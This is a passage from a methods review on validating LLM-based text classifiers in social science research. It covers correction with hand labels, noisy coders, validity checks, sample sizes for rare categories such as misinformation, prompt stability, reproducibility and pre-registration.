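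Card quotes Yang and colleagues' estimate that most studies need about 800 to 1,000 hand labels before design-based supervised learning helps. He thinks they may have judged the benefit partly against the uncorrected LLM estimates, which have misleadingly small margins of error. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that correction with a hand-labelled subset made their results valid again but less precise. Combining several open models into one classifier recovered much of the lost precision, because better predictions leave less for the hand labels to correct.

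The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) similarly argue in *Large Language Models* that a researcher who uses an LLM to measure a concept needs a small validation sample to correct the model's errors. The methods set no fixed size for that sample. In the two-party example, the size depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, how common misinformation is and how often the classifier is wrong.

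### When the hand labels are wrong

All these corrections move the result towards what the hand labels show, including any mistakes in those labels. Suppose the people who check the sample wrongly label 3% of party B's true posts as misinformation but make no errors on party A's. The corrected share for party B would then be about 12.7% instead of 10%, and the false gap would return.

Research teams often have two coders label a sample and ask an expert to settle some of the cases. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the correction to this arrangement by applying the formula twice. The expert's decisions first correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the classifier's.

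In one simulation, a classifier labelled 50,000 texts, two coders labelled a random 10% of them, and an expert reviewed about a quarter of those, mostly texts on which the coders disagreed. The expert also had to review some texts on which the coders agreed, because two coders can make the same mistake. The method's margins of error were reliable. In the simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, its typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the coders' labels contained useful information. The method assumes that the expert is right, or at least that the expert's decision is what the researcher wants to measure.

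Some texts may have no single correct label, even for an expert. For these, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range of results instead of one corrected estimate, and using disagreement between LLMs to identify the texts that are open to interpretation. In a simple version, suppose 80 of party B's 1,000 posts are clearly misinformation and another 40 could reasonably be labelled either way. Party B's share is then between 8% and 12%. If party A's is between 9% and 11%, which party posts more misinformation depends on how the researcher labels the unclear posts.

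## How researchers validate a classifier before using it

Researchers can correct for labelling errors only if people have labelled some of the texts by hand. The same hand labels let researchers validate a classifier, which means checking that its labels measure what they are meant to measure before relying on them. Much of the published advice on labelling with LLMs leaves out validation.

### How often researchers check

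Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested LLMs as labellers of social science texts or gave guidance on using them. Of these, 85 recommended LLM labelling, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregarded validation. Only four papers warned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in a later statistical analysis. These counts describe the advice researchers were getting, not what researchers did in their own studies.

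For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 articles published in leading social science journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 in which researchers had prompted an LLM to measure a social concept. These articles contained 50 tasks, nearly all of them labelling. The articles reported no validation for 8 tasks, and 5 of these produced data for an article's main analysis. For 29 tasks, researchers referred to the concept with only a word or short phrase, such as "offensive", and left the model to interpret it.

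Many of the checks researchers did report were weak. For 39 tasks they compared the LLM's output with another measure of the same concept, usually labels from people, but in one study this comparison covered 50 of 68,000 posts. For 8 tasks they compared it with the output of a ready-made tool, such as a word-counting program, and for 6 of these they had not checked that the tool worked on their texts. Agreement with an unchecked tool is weak evidence that the LLM is accurate, because both could be wrong.

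Comparison with existing labels is also only one of six checks that Desai and colleagues describe. The table applies them to a classifier that scores manifesto sentences on climate policy:

| Kind of validity | What the researcher could check |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the highest-scoring sentences look supportive to a reader? |
| Convergent | Do the scores match those of human coders or an expert survey? |
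| Hypothesis | Do they reproduce well-supported findings, such as coalition agreements falling between the member parties? |
| Predictive | Do they match how the parties later vote on climate bills? |
| Discriminant | Does a sentence about protecting local wildlife leave the climate score unchanged? |
| Content | Do the scores cover energy, transport and farming as well as emission targets? |

For 28 of the 42 tasks with any validation, the researchers used only one of these checks. Relying on existing labels alone can carry over their mistakes. If the human coders counted wildlife protection as climate policy, a model that does the same will be scored as correct.

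### Why each task needs its own test

Researchers sometimes skip validation because a model did well in someone else's study. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, tested how safe that is. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from recently published social science articles. The data came from password-protected archives or directly from the original researchers, so GPT-4 had probably not seen the labels in training. The table shows how its scores varied across the tasks:

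| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

In nine of the 27 tasks, precision or recall was below 0.5. Two tasks that used the same collection of political speeches had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81, so a good result on one category did not mean a good result on another in the same texts.

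GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably have a higher median. But the choice of model still mattered in *Magic Words or Methodical Work* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026), which compared six open-weight (downloadable) models on four political science tasks. A different model came first on each task, and the gap in F1 between the best and worst models could exceed 0.15.

### From the codebook to the final test

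Validation starts with the codebook. Researchers can audit it by reading the model's mistakes, as Tai and Li did. Desai and colleagues add that researchers should write a precise definition even if they leave it out of the prompt, because otherwise they have nothing to check the labels against.

She then draws a random sample of texts, and at least two people label them using the same codebook as the model. Pangakis and colleagues recommend subject experts for this, not students or crowd workers. The coders should work separately and not see the model's answers, because a suggested label can sway them. She calculates Krippendorff's alpha from these labels before the coders discuss and settle their disagreements, since the settled labels would show perfect agreement.

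*Integrating Large Language Models in Political Discourse Studies on Social Media* (Marino and Giglietto, 2024) describes a project that followed most of these steps. Its aim was to identify political links among those that Italians saw on Facebook before the 2018 and 2022 elections. Seven scholars first labelled the same 200 links and reached an alpha of 0.812. They then labelled a random sample of 4,190 links, drawn in proportion from each election and month. Marino and Giglietto used some of these labels to fine-tune an OpenAI model and the rest to evaluate it. The fine-tuned model had a precision of 0.911 and a recall of 0.883.

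A researcher who plans to try several prompts should split her labelled texts, develop the prompts on one part, and test the final prompt once on the other. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) used 250 texts for development and 1,000 for the final test. If the prompt will contain labelled examples, McLaren and colleagues recommend three parts: one to supply the examples, one for comparing prompts and models, and one for the final test. A researcher who gives the model the human coders' codebook unchanged can do without the development part.

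The held-out texts matter because the top score among many prompts is partly luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 250 texts, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 85% by chance. Real prompts tend to make similar mistakes, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller, but she can measure it only on fresh texts. If she rewrites the prompt after a poor final test, those texts become development data and she needs new ones.

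Researchers should report precision and recall for each category. GPT-4's recall was higher than its precision in 20 of the 27 tasks that Pangakis and colleagues tested, so it was better at finding candidates for people to review than at giving final labels. Researchers should also report how many texts the model refused to label and what they did with them. In the studies that Desai and colleagues reviewed, some researchers discarded refused texts, and one team asked again until the model gave a number. Either choice can distort a comparison between parties if the model refuses one party's posts more often.

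Next, she repeats the calculation for each party, year, language and type of source she intends to compare. An average score can hide a weakness like the one Verhoeven and colleagues' classifier had with right-leaning publishers.

Finally, the researcher changes details that should not affect her conclusion, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the categories and the choice of model, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. In one of McLaren and colleagues' tasks, telling Llama 3.1 to act as an expert cut its F1 from 0.57 to 0.23, while asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 0.64. Baumann and colleagues recommend rerunning the whole statistical analysis with each set of labels and publishing all the results, including p-values and effect sizes.

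### How many posts to label

Almost half of Marino and Giglietto's sample was political, so random sampling gave them plenty of examples of both categories. Misinformation is usually much rarer, so people have to label many more posts to find enough examples of it.

Suppose a researcher expects a recall of about 80% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of true misinformation posts she needs is

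n = 1.96² × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.05² ≈ 246

If misinformation makes up 2% of posts, a researcher has to label about 246 / 0.02 = 12,300 randomly drawn posts to find 246 examples of it. If she wants equally precise estimates for each of two parties, she needs about 12,300 posts from each.

Published recommendations are for much smaller samples. Pangakis and colleagues recommend 250 to 1,250 texts, but add that categories with prevalence below 1% may need far more. At 2% prevalence, 1,250 random posts would contain about 25 misinformation posts, and the margin of error for recall would be about 16 points. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, used 1,000 hand-labelled posts, about 1% of its data. It cites simulations in which 1% was enough if the coders' reliability exceeded 0.7. But the margin of error for recall depends on how many true cases people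 label, and hardly at all on the share of the dataset they cover. A 1% sample of 98,000 posts would contain only about 20 cases of a category with 2% prevalence.

Labelling more of the likely cases reduces the work, as in the test for bias. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 posts are misinformation, and the classifier flags 6,500 posts, including 1,600 of those 2,000. Labelling about 285 flagged posts would be enough to estimate precision with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Estimating recall with the same margin would still take about 11,400 labels in total, because recall also depends on the unflagged posts.

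She also needs a way to find likely misses. She could use a second, looser prompt that flags anything doubtful. Suppose this picks out another 10,000 posts, which include 360 of the 400 missed ones. She then draws a random sample from each group:

| | Posts | Posts labelled | Misinformation found | Posts that each one represents | Estimated misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 6,500 | 800 | 197 | 8.1 | 1,601 |
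| Flagged only by the looser prompt | 10,000 | 2,000 | 72 | 5 | 360 |
| All other posts | 83,500 | 2,000 | 1 | 41.8 | 42 |

The estimated recall is 1,601 / (1,601 + 360 + 42), or 80%. The margin of error is about 5 points, as before, but she has labelled 4,800 posts instead of 12,300. Without the weights, she would divide 197 by 270 and report a recall of 73%. She also can't skip the last group, because she doesn't know beforehand how little misinformation it contains.

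In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), researchers grouped arguments by a model's confidence that they were political, sampled from each group, and collected three human labels for every sampled argument.

### When models agree with each other

Agreement between several LLMs would be a good substitute for expensive hand labels if the models made unrelated mistakes. Suppose three models each choose between two labels and are right on 90% of texts. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong together on only 0.1% of texts, so a unanimous label would almost always be right.

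Suppose instead that the models all make the same mistakes because they learned from much the same web pages. They agree on every text, and their shared label is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only 73% of texts. High agreement can therefore come from shared errors as well as from accuracy, and a researcher can't tell which without an outside check. Real models, such as the four that Stolwijk and colleagues tested on YouTube replies, fall between these extremes.

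Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. When models label a text differently, at least one is wrong or the text is open to interpretation, so the text is worth having a person read. Having one model label the same text several times can help in the same way. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times. It gave the same label every time for 85% of texts, and its accuracy on those was 19 points higher than on the rest.

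### When people disagree with the model

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* challenges the usual practice of counting every difference from a human label as the model's error. It argues that if people disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the model, and on the same texts, the text and the codebook probably allow both answers.

The researchers tested this by setting aside one of their three coders at a time. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, the 13 LLMs' average agreement with the coder set aside was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed and 0.66 where they were split. The researchers then rewrote the codebook for the study of texts from Cold War crises, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed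 with the coders nearly as much as the coders agreed with each other. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The coders labelled the same texts both times, so some of their improvement may have come from familiarity with the texts.

Some researchers conclude that validation should test both whether the model matches a person and whether a text and a codebook lead to a stable label. In their procedure, people first label a small random sample and revise the codebook. The researcher then runs several LLMs on more texts, drops any that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, and has people read the texts on which the remaining models differ. Finally, the researcher revises the codebook until clearer rules no longer settle the disagreements.

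The evidence for the procedure is good, but the benchmark was low. The coders were the three researchers, who had no training on the tasks and did not discuss hard cases. In the seven less reliable studies their average alpha was 0.28, so a model could match them without being reliable. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. None of the 14 categories concerned whether a statement was true, so the argument applies better to topics and party positions than to misinformation. If two coders disagree about whether a senator has resigned, for example, one of them is wrong, and the Senate's list of members would show which.

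Marino and Giglietto also question human labels, because LLMs are trained on such broad data that they may draw on information the human coders lack. This is a reason to give coders who label factual claims the evidence and enough time to read it.

### Getting the same labels again

Other researchers should be able to repeat the labelling, but companies change and withdraw their models. GPT-3 Curie, which Marino and Giglietto fine-tuned, was no longer available by the time they published. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, counted four new versions of ChatGPT between July 2024 and March 2025, and warned that using the newest models conflicts with the norm that studies should be replicable. Updates don't always change results much. When Pangakis and Wolken reran 14 tasks on GPT-4 seven months later, accuracy rose by only 0.007. But researchers can't know in advance how much an update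 will change their results, and they can't rerun the labelling once a company withdraws the model.

A researcher who archives an open-weight model avoids this problem, but she should record exactly which model she used, since the name alone can be misleading. McLaren and colleagues found that the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 were built on models from two different companies, which the names in the software they used did not indicate. They recommend reporting the version, the full prompt, the settings, any labelled examples and the hardware. If she uses a commercial model, she can still archive every label it produced, so that others can repeat the statistics, though not the labelling. According to *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, economists already face similar problems with licensed software and online services, whose outputs they can preserve.

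A model may give different answers to the same prompt. To get repeatable labels, researchers often set the model's temperature to zero, because temperature controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that this setting did not guarantee identical answers to identical prompts. One reason is that splitting the calculations across many processors can introduce tiny numerical differences, which may be enough to change the label of a borderline text.

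Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, turned such checks into a score. They run the same prompt 30 times on the same texts, treat each run as a coder and calculate Krippendorff's alpha. They then use a separate program to paraphrase the prompt, mildly at first and then increasingly freely, and calculate alpha across the versions. As with human coders, they treat 0.8 as a rough guide, not a pass mark.

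On 12 labelling tasks, GPT-3.5 mostly gave consistent answers when the same prompt was repeated, but rewording the prompt had a larger effect. On seven of the tasks, including stance towards Donald Trump and the tone of news articles, agreement (measured by alpha) soon fell below 0.8 or fluctuated a lot, even with fairly mild paraphrases. For survey answers about the country's most important issue, much of the instability came from replies in the wrong format, and agreement rose sharply once the researchers removed them. The tests cost about $158 in total, and a smaller version would cost as little as $3.

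### Registering choices in advance

Stability checks also show how much freedom a researcher has to choose the labels that suit her. She can limit that freedom by registering her plan, which means publishing a dated copy before she sees the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend that the plan state the hypotheses and statistical tests, the rules for choosing the model and prompt, and the alternative set-ups she will run as a check. Afterwards she reports every model and prompt she tried.

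Registering a rule for choosing the model is more practical than naming one, because a better model may appear or the company may withdraw the chosen one before labelling starts. For example, the researcher could plan to use whichever of three models has the highest macro F1 on 500 development texts, and to abandon automatic labelling if recall is below 70% for either party on the held-out sample. *How to train your stochastic parrot* tested LLM labels on political texts in a series of pre-registered analyses. Registration prevents researchers from choosing labels by the results they produce, but it does not ensure that the registered prompt is good.

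### How much validation is enough

Researchers disagree about whether stability checks can replace hand labels. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) calls a stability check a "useful shortcut" for judging a model's reliability without a validation procedure. Barrie and colleagues recommend the check as a first step to see whether a prompt is worth validating, and warn that a stable classifier can still be wrong. Pangakis and colleagues insist on human labels for every new task.

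Low stability is a good reason to reject a prompt, but high stability is weak evidence that its labels are correct, particularly for misinformation. A model that learned in 2026 that Thom Tillis was a senator and has no access to newer information would probably label "Thom Tillis is no longer a senator" false in every run and under every paraphrase, even for a post from February 2027, after his term had ended.

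Researchers also disagree over how many hand labels are needed. McLaren and colleagues consider a few hundred usually sufficient for choosing between models, which is enough to detect a difference as large as 0.15 in F1. Measuring recall for a rare category takes thousands. Baumann and colleagues doubt that choosing a good model is enough to prevent wrong conclusions. Using hand labels to pick the best model for each hypothesis reduced the rate of wrong conclusions by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

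The number of labels a researcher needs depends on how she will use the classifier. If people will read every flagged post, she mainly needs to know how many posts it misses. If she wants to report that the share of posts containing misinformation is 3 percentage points higher for one party than another, she needs error rates for each party or a statistical correction, and either may take thousands of hand labels. A researcher who can get only 200 labels may do better to leave out the classifier and report what those 200 posts show, with a wide margin of error.
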